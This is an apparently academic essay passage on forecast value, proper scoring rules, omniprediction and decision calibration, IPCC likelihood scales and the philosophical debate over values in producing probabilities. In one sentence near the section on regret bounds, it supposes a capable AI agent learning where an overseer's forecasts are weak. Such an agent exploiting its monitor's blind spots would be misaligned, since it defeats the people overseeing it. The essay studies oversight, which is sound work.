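Without a forecast, each of them can only grit every night or never. The probabilities leave both better off, while a yes-or-no warning suits only one of them. If the service warns when the probability is above 10 per cent, a farmer who obeys every warning spends more than with no forecast. If it warns only when the probability is above 50 per cent, the manager spends 150,000 euros more than with the probabilities.

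Forecasters summarise such comparisons as relative economic value (REV). Write E for a user's average expense:

$$\mathrm{REV} = \frac{E_{\text{climatology}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climatology}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A REV of 0 means the forecast is worth no more than climatology, which here means knowing only how often the event happens. A REV of 1 means it is as good as perfect foresight. The model's probabilities have a REV of 0.72 for the manager and 0.2 for the farmer, and the 10 per cent warning has a REV of −0.7 for the farmer. A forecast's REV therefore varies with the user's C/L, forming a curve. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that this curve always peaks where C/L equals the frequency of the event, which is the manager's situation. With ice on 10 per cent of nights, always gritting and never gritting cost the manager the same, so information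 about particular nights is worth the most.

Researchers compute REV in two ways. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a model of extreme rain over the next six hours, tries every available threshold for each user and reports the highest value. A user with a C/L of 0.1 is scored as acting at 0.2 if that would have cost less. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) has every user act at their own C/L, so a model that overstates its probabilities loses value. The second method is the better test of the division of labour, because users who have to work out from old records how often a 20 per cent forecast comes true are doing part of the forecaster's job.

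### Machine-learned ensembles

The probabilities usually come from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or include random variation. If 15 of 50 forecasts show ice on the road, the probability of ice is 0.3. The usual benchmark is ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 40 years of reconstructed weather. Tested on 2019 weather, the model had a better accuracy score than ENS for 97.4 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The paper illustrates the model's economic value with a hypothetical heatwave of a kind that comes about once in seven years, and relief supplies that cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent. One day ahead, GenCast's REV was 1.9 times that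 of ENS. For tropical cyclones, at a C/L of 0.01, GenCast's REV exceeded that of ENS by 11 per cent one day ahead, 38 per cent at three days and 106 per cent at five.

Such ratios can make a model look more useful than it is. A rise in REV from 0.1 to 0.2 is a gain of 100 per cent, but the user still gets only a fifth of the benefit of perfect foresight.

In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's next ensemble, FGN, on data from 2023. FGN matched GenCast's REV for extreme heat and exceeded it for extreme wind. For cyclone tracks, FGN had the higher REV at almost every C/L for which either model beat climatology. The gain was largest at small C/L and long lead times, which matter most to people preparing for a cyclone.

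ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside the physics-based system. A later ECMWF newsletter reports that it typically reduces medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent. Rain forecasts improved by about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports gains of up to 25 per cent for conditions above the surface, but the physics-based ensemble was still better for wind speed ten metres above the ground. The paper gives accuracy scores but no REV, so a crane operator could use it to choose an ensemble for wind but not to estimate how much money either would save.

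Average scores can also hide large differences between events. Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025. Both ECMWF ensembles forecast too little rain, and AIFS ENS was further off, probably in part because its grid is coarser (about 30 kilometres against 9). Two weeks later, AIFS ENS forecast the temperatures of a heatwave in France more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did.

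*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble, which gives probabilities, with Aardvark, an AI model that issues a single forecast. One day ahead, Aardvark had value for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for users between 0.01 and 0.89. The ensemble's advantage was smaller for unusually strong winds, where it had value for users from 0.04 to 0.25 and Aardvark for those from 0.08 to 0.28. Users between 0.25 and 0.28 were therefore better off with the single forecast. By day 7, neither model had any value for strong winds.

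Users with very small C/L ratios get the least help. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* finds that the models it tests provide little value below a C/L of 0.01 for rain, wind and air-pressure patterns. This may be partly because, with 50 forecasts, the lowest probability above zero is 2 per cent, so a user with a threshold of 0.1 per cent has to act whenever a single forecast shows the event. Larger ensembles would help, and AI makes them quick to produce. FGN takes under a minute to generate a 15-day forecast on one chip. These users face losses hundreds of times larger than the cost of the precaution, as would an overseer guarding against catastrophe.

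### Why the division works for weather

A ski resort and a fruit grower want different weather, but they can agree that a thermometer reads minus two degrees. The weather record does have flaws, though. Price and colleagues left rain out of their main results because they had too little confidence in the rainfall data, and they scored GenCast and ENS against two different reconstructions of the same weather.

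The outcomes also arrive quickly and in large numbers. GenCast covers about a million grid points, so at any moment an average of about 100 points are having weather that each sees one time in 10,000. Neighbouring points share the same heatwave, so these count as far fewer than 100 independent tests. Still, a year of forecasts gives a usable record even for rare extremes, and nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI systems.

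Users' actions barely affect the weather, which may be the biggest advantage. Gritting a road doesn't change the air temperature, so P(o | a) is the same for every action and the service can publish a single probability. The temperature can also be measured whether or not the truck went out, whereas an overseer that blocks an action can't observe what the action would have caused.

This works only because the service forecasts wind and temperature and leaves users to predict the damage. If it forecast deaths from a cyclone, a good forecast would prompt an evacuation, few people would die, and the forecast would look wrong. The manager's figure of 10,000 euros for an icy night therefore includes a forecast of how many cars will skid and what the accidents will cost, as well as a value judgment. The service can keep value judgments out of its forecasts partly because users combine the two in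 their own estimates of loss.

### A scoring rule is an average over users

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. But every real model gets some probabilities wrong, and the scoring rule determines which of those errors count most.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper scoring rule is a weighted average over decision problems with different thresholds. Take users with every possible threshold c between 0 and 1, and scale their losses so that L is 1 and the precaution costs c. If the event happens and the user took no precaution, the user loses 1 − c more than with perfect foresight. If the user took the precaution and nothing happened, the waste is c. Write this regret as ℓ<sub>c</sub>(p, y), where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

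$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 \ell_c(p,y)\, w(c)\, dc$$

and scoring rules differ in the weight w(c) that they give to each threshold.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It gives users at every threshold c the same weight, w(c) = 2. If ice forms after a forecast of p, the users with thresholds above p took no precaution, and adding up their weighted losses, 2(1 − c), from p to 1 gives (1 − p)². If no ice forms, the users with thresholds below p gritted unnecessarily, and adding up their weighted losses, 2c, from 0 to p gives p². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its weight is w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, so the score gives a user at 0.01 about 25 times the weight of one at 0.5.

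The weights can decide which of two models wins. Here are two calibrated models for the same 1,000 nights, with lower scores better:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower forecast | 0% on 600 nights, none icy | 5% on 900 nights, 45 icy |
| Higher forecast | 25% on 400 nights, 100 icy | 55% on 100 nights, 55 icy |
| Manager's expense (threshold 0.1) | 400,000 euros | 550,000 euros |
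| Farmer's expense (threshold 0.5) | 200,000 euros | 190,000 euros |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.0675 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.225 | 0.247 |

Model A is better for the manager because it identifies 600 safe nights, while Model B is better for the farmer, who needs to know when ice is more likely than not. An agency that picks the model with the better Brier score chooses B, and one that uses the logarithmic score chooses A. Either agency favours one user over the other, perhaps without noticing. Even the Brier score's equal weights are a choice, because scaling every loss to 1 gives a hospital the same weight as a vegetable garden. Price and colleagues point out that the Brier score ignores the decision rule people will apply to the probabilities, and they also report REV at many ratios.

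Weather models inherit such weights from training. Both FGN and AIFS ENS learned by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for temperature is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\, dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the observed temperature, and the bracketed term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the event "at most z degrees", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all temperatures. It gives the range from 12 to 13 degrees the same weight as the range from 0 to 1, although the road manager cares almost entirely about the range from 0 to 1.

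Engineers must also decide how much relative weight to give errors in wind, humidity and other variables. Alet and colleagues halved the weight on one group of variables to limit overfitting. They also found honeycomb-shaped flaws in FGN's forecasts, mostly in variables with small weights, such as humidity high in the atmosphere. The reasons for the weights were technical, but a user who depends on a variable with a small weight still gets a worse forecast.

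### Karaca's argument about training

Philosophers have raised a related objection to Jeffrey. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) argues that developers make value judgments while building a model, before anyone decides whether to accept its results.

His main example is a bank that trains a model to classify credit applicants as low or high risk. The model multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or savings, by a weight, adds up the results and approves the application if the total is above a cut-off. Training adjusts the weights and the cut-off to reduce the total penalty for mistakes on past applicants. In cost-sensitive training, the penalty for rejecting a good customer differs from the penalty for accepting a bad one. A bank will make the first penalty larger if it values growth, or the second if it values security. These two choices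 produce different models from the same records, and it is impossible to tell from the records which model is right.

Penalising missed cases and false alarms equally doesn't avoid the problem. If 1 patient in 100 has cancer, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate. That would satisfy only someone who thinks a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary check-up. Karaca concludes that social values are essential to both building and evaluating such models.

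Jeffrey could reply that the bank's model issues verdicts, whereas he had said that scientists should issue probabilities. If the model gave each applicant's chance of default, both banks could use it with their own thresholds. Karaca acknowledges in a footnote that such models can be probabilistic, but the model in his worked example isn't, so the example is a stronger objection to issuing verdicts than to issuing probabilities.

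An example from *Omnipredictors* strengthens his argument. Suppose each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the true chance of the event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The developers use only models that draw a straight line between cases where one should act and cases where one shouldn't. For a user with a threshold of 0.5, the right line is x₁ = x₂. For a user with a threshold of 0.25, it is 3x₁ = x₂, which has a different slope. Moving the cut-off on the first user's model shifts the line without changing its slope, so it never produces the second user's line. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because a model trained for the first user's losses gives the same score to some cases that the second user needs to tell apart, and recalibration can't separate them.

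### One predictor for a whole family of losses

An omnipredictor, the formal counterpart of Jeffrey's single probability, is meant to keep that information. Given a family of losses, a benchmark class H of rival rules and an error ε, the predictor p must satisfy, for every loss ℓ in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),\, y)\big] \le \min_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),\, y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

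Here x is the information about a case, y is the outcome, and k<sub>ℓ</sub> turns a probability into the action with the lowest expected loss. The same p has to be used for every user, even though the best rival h can differ between users.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, have weather agencies in mind, among others, and their method relies on the decomposition into thresholds described above. They explain that the definition needs a benchmark class because a predictor that matched every conceivable rule would have to learn the true probability in every case. With ten measurements per case, the known worst-case bounds imply that halving the error could take about 4,000 times as much data, whereas it takes about four times as much with a suitably limited benchmark class.

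The first method for building omnipredictors used multicalibration. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated overall and within each of many groups, such as bridges, shaded roads and coastal roads. To build one, an algorithm looks for a group and a stated probability where ice forms more or less often than stated, corrects the predictor there, and repeats until it finds no more mismatches.

A rule that grits only bridges can't do better overall than comparing the predictor's probability with C/L. Multicalibration means that, among the cases given 0.3, ice is as common on bridges as elsewhere, so either gritting all of them or gritting none would do at least as well as gritting only the bridges. Comparing 0.3 with C/L picks the better of those two options. The same holds for the cases at 0.4, 0.5 and so on. The user's losses enter only in the comparison with C/L, so the same predictor works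 for every user.

For actions that come in degrees, such as how much grit to spread, the proof also requires convex losses. Roughly, this means each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the step before. *Omnipredictors* shows that multicalibration may not be enough without this condition. Multicalibration may also fail to perform as well as rules that apply a cut-off to the functions in the benchmark class.

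### How much data an omnipredictor needs

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than omniprediction needs. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* replaces full calibration with the weaker requirement that the predicted and actual numbers of events agree on each side of every threshold. The predictor must also be right on average over groups derived from the losses and the benchmark rules. With these two conditions, learning for a very broad family of losses takes about as much data as learning for a single loss.

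The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for an error of ε. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the benchmark class.

| Goal | Cases needed | With ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule for one loss | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Omnipredictor, by an earlier method (2023) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Omnipredictor, by the methods of 2025 and 2026 | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibrated predictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

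The predictor in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* makes random choices, so two identical roads could get different probabilities on the same night. This would be a problem for a weather service and a worse one for a hospital. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed it for much broader families of losses without needing appreciably more data. Making one random choice in advance and keeping it can ruin the calibration if a few kinds of case are very common, so Noarov and Roth's algorithm keeps predictions closer to the observed frequency the more often a kind of case has appeared. This reduces the role of chance in the common cases, where a bad draw would do the most harm.

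All these sample sizes assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study forecasts made one after another when the outcomes may follow any pattern. They measure regret, a user's total loss minus that of the best benchmark rule. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of T cases and a proper loss between 0 and 1 for which the regret is at least T/12, even if the benchmark class contains only two simple rules, so regret can exceed 83,000 after a million forecasts.

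The proof uses losses that jump at a threshold, like those of a user with a fixed C/L. For a smoother family that includes the squared and logarithmic losses, Liu and colleagues give a forecaster whose regret grows only as the cube root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no forecaster can do substantially better for the whole family. If the service can list a finite number of users' losses in advance, a forecaster can keep regret growing only as the square root of T, even when those losses jump.

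The negative result should matter little to a weather service, because the weather doesn't adapt to exploit errors in forecasts. It is more relevant to an overseer whose cases come from a capable agent, which might learn where the forecasts are weak.

### Limits, and decision calibration

Someone has to choose the benchmark class and the family of losses before training. If none of the benchmark rules uses altitude, a predictor can ignore altitude and still satisfy the definition, even if altitude affects which roads freeze.

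Most of the results also concern yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome is a quantity, no single number is best for every loss. In an example adapted from *Omnipredictors*, there is a 40 per cent chance of no rain and a 60 per cent chance of between 8 and 10 millimetres, with every amount in that range equally likely. A user whose loss grows with the square of the error should plan for the mean, 5.4 millimetres. A user whose loss grows in proportion to the error should plan for the median, about 8.3 millimetres. Neither number can be calculated from the other. *Omnipredictors* extends the guarantee to several outcomes and to quantities by predicting a distribution. Gibbs and Tibshirani extend theirs to forecasts of a single mean or quantile, but describe predicting several quantities at once as considerably harder and still an open problem.

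Full calibration becomes very hard to check as the number of outcomes grows, because each distinct forecast needs many cases. If probabilities come in steps of 10 per cent, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. With many outcomes, most forecasts would never come up often enough to check.

Not every miscalibration does harm, however. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who gives a 40 per cent chance of rain on days when the true frequency is 20 per cent, and 60 per cent on days when it is 80 per cent. A user who takes an umbrella above 50 per cent would make the same choices with the correct figures, and so loses nothing. But a user with a threshold of 30 per cent would carry an umbrella on the 40 per cent days, when the true frequency is too low to justify it. Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration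 by the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from corrected forecasts.

Decision calibration, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the same idea to many outcomes. Suppose a festival organiser faces five kinds of weather (dry, drizzle, heavy rain, snow and gale) and can only go ahead or cancel. On the days when the forecasts lead her to go ahead, each kind of weather has to occur as often as they predict on average, and likewise on the days when they lead her to cancel. That requires ten comparisons for this organiser, and the forecasts don't have to be right for each of the 1,001 possible distributions. The condition has to hold for every organiser in the chosen family, but if the number of actions is limited, the data required grow at a manageable rate with the number of outcomes.

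The organiser then gets two assurances that full calibration would also give her. Her average loss will be what the forecasts led her to expect, and she couldn't have done better by reading the forecasts differently. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call these "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Under decision calibration, "no regrets" covers only the decision rules that users in the family would follow.

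An auditor can't always check the second assurance, even for yes-or-no outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough if users may reinterpret the probabilities however they like. Checking becomes feasible if a reinterpretation may never reverse the order of two probabilities. They also show that a long-established recalibration method does nearly as well as the best such reinterpretation for every proper loss at once. The method merges neighbouring forecasts whenever the event was less frequent after the higher one.

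Decision calibration is a partial remedy because someone must first fix the outcomes and the number of actions. If the organiser later gets the option of moving the festival indoors, a guarantee for two actions no longer covers her choice. If the service never forecast lightning, she can't learn its probability by recalibrating the other five.

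## Climate assessments: value judgments in producing a probability

Weather services can check their probabilities against thousands of outcomes. Climate scientists have only one planet and forecast decades ahead, so they have to judge how much to trust each model and set of measurements. Philosophers who reject Jeffrey's reply to Rudner have looked for value judgments in that work.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports to 195 governments, including oil exporters and low-lying island states. Their losses differ widely, so they need probabilities for the same reason as the road manager and the farmer. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee wrote for a workshop on assessment methods, explains that authors judge how certain each finding is, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line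 by line. The authors may then revise the full report slightly to match the summary.

### The likelihood and confidence scales

The authors' vocabulary comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Their likelihood scale has seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
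| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Under the guidance, a full probability distribution or a numerical range is preferable to these terms when authors have enough information to give one.

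The second scale gives the authors' confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. It depends on how good the evidence is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. According to the guidance, readers should not interpret it as a probability. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Confidence is also hard to use in calculating an expected loss, because the formula does not include it. A planner who reads that something has a 5 per cent chance, with medium confidence, has to decide alone whether to plan for 5 per cent or for 10.

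Some of the guidance concerns what matters to readers. Authors should report low-confidence findings only in areas of "major concern", and they should describe unlikely outcomes that could have severe effects. This advice affects which probabilities governments see, but it is not a reason to raise or lower any of them.

### How the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The fifth assessment, in 2013, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, the same range that an American scientific panel gave in 1979. The sixth assessment narrowed this to between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

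Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the relevant chapter of the sixth assessment, explain how they did it. Early IPCC reports had relied mainly on the sensitivities of climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans and land. The sixth assessment left those figures out and used four lines of evidence, each of which draws on models in a less direct way:

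| Evidence | Central estimate (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical processes, such as changes in clouds | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Measured warming since the 19th century | 2.5–3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | none given | 1.5–5.0 |
| Combined | 3 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 |

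Emergent constraints use disagreements among models. For example, high-sensitivity models generally show more warming after the 1970s than low-sensitivity ones, so the recorded warming indicates which sensitivities are plausible. Several such studies put the 95th percentile of sensitivity as low as 4 degrees, and none put it above 5. But the studies reuse many of the same models, and the method is so new that it may have undiscovered errors. Forster and colleagues therefore "conservatively added" uncertainty and gave a very likely range of 1.5 to 5 degrees.

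The team worked to the nearest half degree for the combined estimate. The physical evidence and the measured warming supported a lower end of 2 degrees for the very likely range. Emergent constraints supported an upper end of 5, and a statistical combination of the other evidence gave about the same figure. Information about the likely range was incomplete, so the team set its ends at 2.5 and 4 degrees, each about halfway between the best estimate of 3 and the corresponding end of the very likely range.

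The reasons for adding uncertainty were scientific, but no formula determined how much to add, and "conservative" means different things to different governments. A wider range is cautious for a coastal city that might have to prepare for 5 degrees of warming, but it may not be for a country that would lose heavily by closing its coal mines sooner than necessary.

The published ranges can also leave a user without an answer. Suppose a port would build a higher sea wall if the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 degrees were more than 10 per cent. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between its two ends, the chance is about 17 per cent for a sensitivity above 4 degrees and 5 per cent for one above 5. The chance for 4.5 degrees is between those two figures, so the port can't tell whether to build.

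### Rudner: does stating a probability mean accepting it?

*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) develops Rudner's objection that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is. Before stating one, a scientist chooses how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give. Each choice can have bad consequences. The climate sensitivity team made choices like these when it widened one range and rounded another.

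Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Rudner's successors have failed to refute Jeffrey. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey with a Bayesian account of belief. On this kind of account, a person who is 30 per cent confident that a road will freeze already has that degree of belief, and can report it without also deciding to accept "the probability is 30 per cent".

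Hicks and colleagues reply that real people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate and may break the rules of probability. A scientist with only a vague sense that ice is fairly unlikely has no exact probability in mind and has to choose one. This seems true of people. The IPCC's authors, for example, had to agree on a range that perhaps none of them held beforehand.

But it shows only that values may enter at this point, since someone with a definite probability could just report it. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an ideal Bayesian scientist. He argues that inductive risk does not force such a scientist to make ethical judgments in a way that refutes the value-free ideal, though the scientist should sometimes make them.

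### Douglas: choosing and reading the evidence

In 2000, Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the following years, three groups of pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed. Douglas argued that pathologists should consider these consequences when they classify doubtful slides, which they do well before anyone calculates a probability.

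Suppose 10 of 50 rats clearly have cancer and another 10 are doubtful cases. A pathologist who calls the doubtful cases healthy reports a cancer rate of 20 per cent, and one who calls them cancerous reports 40 per cent. Either could pass on a probability that looks neutral.

Jeffrey's defenders can ask the pathologist for probabilities too. If each doubtful slide has a 50 per cent chance of showing cancer, the expected rate is 30 per cent, and analysts can carry that uncertainty forward without classifying any slide. Henschen also defends an older objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act and held that only the second requires the kind of value judgments Rudner had in mind. A pathologist could therefore aim to believe the truth about each slide and leave regulators to weigh the consequences.

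So Douglas shows that values may enter through the reading of evidence, and easily can when a laboratory records only "cancer" or "no cancer", but she doesn't show that they must. A judgment about which evidence to include is harder to avoid, because nobody can examine everything. Hicks and colleagues point out that analysts want all the accurate data and none of the inaccurate data, and have to trade one aim against the other.

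### Betz: hedging until no reasonable doubt remains

Gregor Betz proposed a different way to avoid value judgments in 2013. Scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range instead of a single figure, or by saying that an outcome is possible without saying how probable it is. If there is practically no chance that the weakened claim is false, they don't need to weigh the harm a false claim would do.

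The IPCC does something like this when it calls a sensitivity above 1.5 degrees "virtually certain". But a government deciding how quickly to cut emissions needs to know more. Hicks and colleagues object that making claims more reliable makes them less informative, and that science has to balance the two. An author who says only that sensitivity is between 1 and 10 degrees will almost certainly be right, but a range that wide won't help the port plan its wall.

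Betz's method therefore works for claims that are both very secure and useful. For other claims, someone has to decide how much information to give up for a smaller chance of error, and that depends partly on what readers would lose if the information were left out. A full probability distribution is better where scientists can produce one, because it covers 4.5 degrees without committing anyone to a single figure.

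### Winsberg and Biddle: priorities in building models

Eric Winsberg and Justin Biddle found value judgments in the history of climate models. A modelling group can't improve everything at once. If it works on temperature before rainfall, it has made a judgment about which predictions matter more. New components have to work with the old ones, so the order of the work affects the model's errors and any probabilities that scientists derive from the model. Many people have made these choices over decades, so nobody can list them all or correct for them.

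Forster and colleagues describe a history that is similarly hard to recover. Modeling groups may retune or discard a model whose results look wrong, and retuning may change its climate sensitivity, intentionally or not. Discarded models may never appear in print. Models also share code, so ten models with similar results aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Leaving the models' own sensitivities out of the final range reduces this problem, but all four lines of evidence still rely on models at some point.

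Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that Winsberg's argument exaggerates the influence of social values. When evidence doesn't settle a modelling choice, modellers may decide by convenience, for instance by using code they already have. Scientists also tend to report coarse estimates of uncertainty, and different modelling choices will often lead to the same coarse estimate.

The published likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 to 4 degrees, and each end lies halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range. If each side of the distribution followed a bell curve, the ends would instead lie 58 per cent of the way out, at about 2.4 and 4.2 degrees. These round to the published figures at the nearest half degree. Rounding would not remove every such difference, since an upper end of 4.3 would have rounded to 4.5.

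Every modelling group has limited time and money, so it must set priorities, and that requires some judgment about what matters. Winsberg and Biddle don't show that this judgment must change a reported probability enough to affect anyone's decision. It may, but the lack of records makes it hard to find out.

### Steele: putting a belief on a public scale

Steele's objection concerns the last step, in which scientists convert their beliefs into the terms policymakers have asked for. Suppose a scientist thinks there is an 89 per cent chance that heatwaves in a region will exceed some limit. "Likely" is true but covers everything from 66 per cent upwards. "Very likely" is defensible too, because the boundary at 90 per cent is fuzzy. A city that would prepare if the chance were above 80 per cent will prepare if it reads "very likely", but can't tell what to do if it reads "likely".

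The author could choose a term by weighing the harm of an unnecessary precaution against the harm of leaving a city unprepared. Or the IPCC could tell authors always to use the strongest term whose stated range includes their probability, which would spare this author the choice. But whoever set the boundaries at 66 and 90 per cent had already determined which users would get a clear answer. Because a few terms must serve many different users, someone has to make this judgment, even if the individual author doesn't.

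Reporting 89 per cent would avoid Steele's problem, but it would weaken Parker's reply to Winsberg and Biddle. Precise figures reveal small differences, due to a model's history, that coarse estimates would hide, so they give early modelling choices more influence over what users read.

### Johnson: are learning algorithms value-laden?

The February 2026 workshop was also meant to recommend how AI might be built into the IPCC's work. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that replacing scientists with learning algorithms would not remove value judgments. No set of past cases determines what will happen next, so every learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond its data. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Johnson argues that engineers who choose assumptions for apparently neutral reasons, such as simplicity, still have to justify preferring simplicity, and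 that the justification will probably depend on what the program is for.

She also thinks a neutral-looking assumption can reflect social values. In one of her examples, researchers testing a sleeping drug ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms. This simplified the analysis, but women ended up taking doses that were too high.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that learning algorithms need assumptions, but denies that this alone makes them value-laden. An engineer can choose an assumption because it seems true of the subject. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits, assuming that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would also be useful in other parts. This assumption about images may be wrong, but it isn't a judgment that any outcome is better than another.

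Some philosophers argue that values have to guide the choice of assumptions because no assumption has an ultimate justification. Ravit Dotan, for example, appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does well in every possible situation. Sterkenburg replies that values wouldn't supply an ultimate justification either, because if they did, they would solve David Hume's problem of why the past is any guide to the future.

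He still concludes that judgments of other kinds are inevitable in practice. LeCun's group wanted to minimise mistakes, but its training method could not work directly with a count of them, so it minimised squared errors instead. The evidence didn't require this substitute. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is value-laden. Henschen distinguishes practical reasons from values, while the philosopher Matthew Brown considers practical reasons no less of a problem.

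Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about underdetermination. The need for an assumption doesn't show that anyone has to choose it for ethical reasons. But an overseer's users should care about the effects of an assumption as well as the designers' motives for making it, because an assumption made for convenience can still move a probability across someone's decision threshold.

### What changes when a machine reports the number

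Johnson allows that a machine might come closer than a person to the ideal Bayesian scientist, and leaves open whether its probabilities could then be free of values. Her main reply is that most learning programs don't just report probabilities but also classify people and help automate decisions.

Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer's guide assigns the program to the assessment stage and leaves interpretation and planning to people, much as Jeffrey would have wanted. Johnson objects that people treat such scores as authoritative and that the scores influence judges' rulings. This is a serious problem for the courts, but it concerns how people use a probability and doesn't show that a value judgment went into producing it.

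The same distinction matters for fairness. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't be equally calibrated for both and also have the same rates of false alarms and misses for both. Johnson rightly treats the choice among these standards as a value judgment. But error rates depend on the cut-off for calling someone high-risk. A court could equalise the rate of false alarms by using different cut-offs for the two groups, without changing the probabilities, though it would have to defend that policy openly.

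A machine that reports fine-grained probabilities removes some of the judgments in the climate case. It can report 89 per cent, so nobody has to choose between "likely" and "very likely". It can give the port a figure for 4.5 degrees. It doesn't need a committee to agree on a range, and it outputs a definite number, so the complaint that real scientists have no definite number to report doesn't apply to it. It can also enter a doubtful slide into later calculations as a 50 per cent chance of cancer.

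But the extra digits don't make the estimate more accurate. If equally reasonable ways of training a machine give 8, 11 and 15 per cent, a report of "11 per cent" looks more secure than it is. A user with a threshold of 10 per cent would want to see all three.

### Training data, priors and when to stop

Models learn from records that people have already interpreted. A model that learns from one group's reading of the rat livers will reproduce that group's treatment of doubtful slides. A model that learns from the sixth assessment may treat 5 degrees as a plain 95th percentile, although that figure includes a margin the authors added to be conservative. If the model's users then add their own safety margin, they will count some of the caution twice.

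LeCun's digits came from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and his group attributed some of the network's errors to writing styles missing from the training set. Someone has to decide whose handwriting a system should be able to read, even if the network only estimates which digit is on the envelope.

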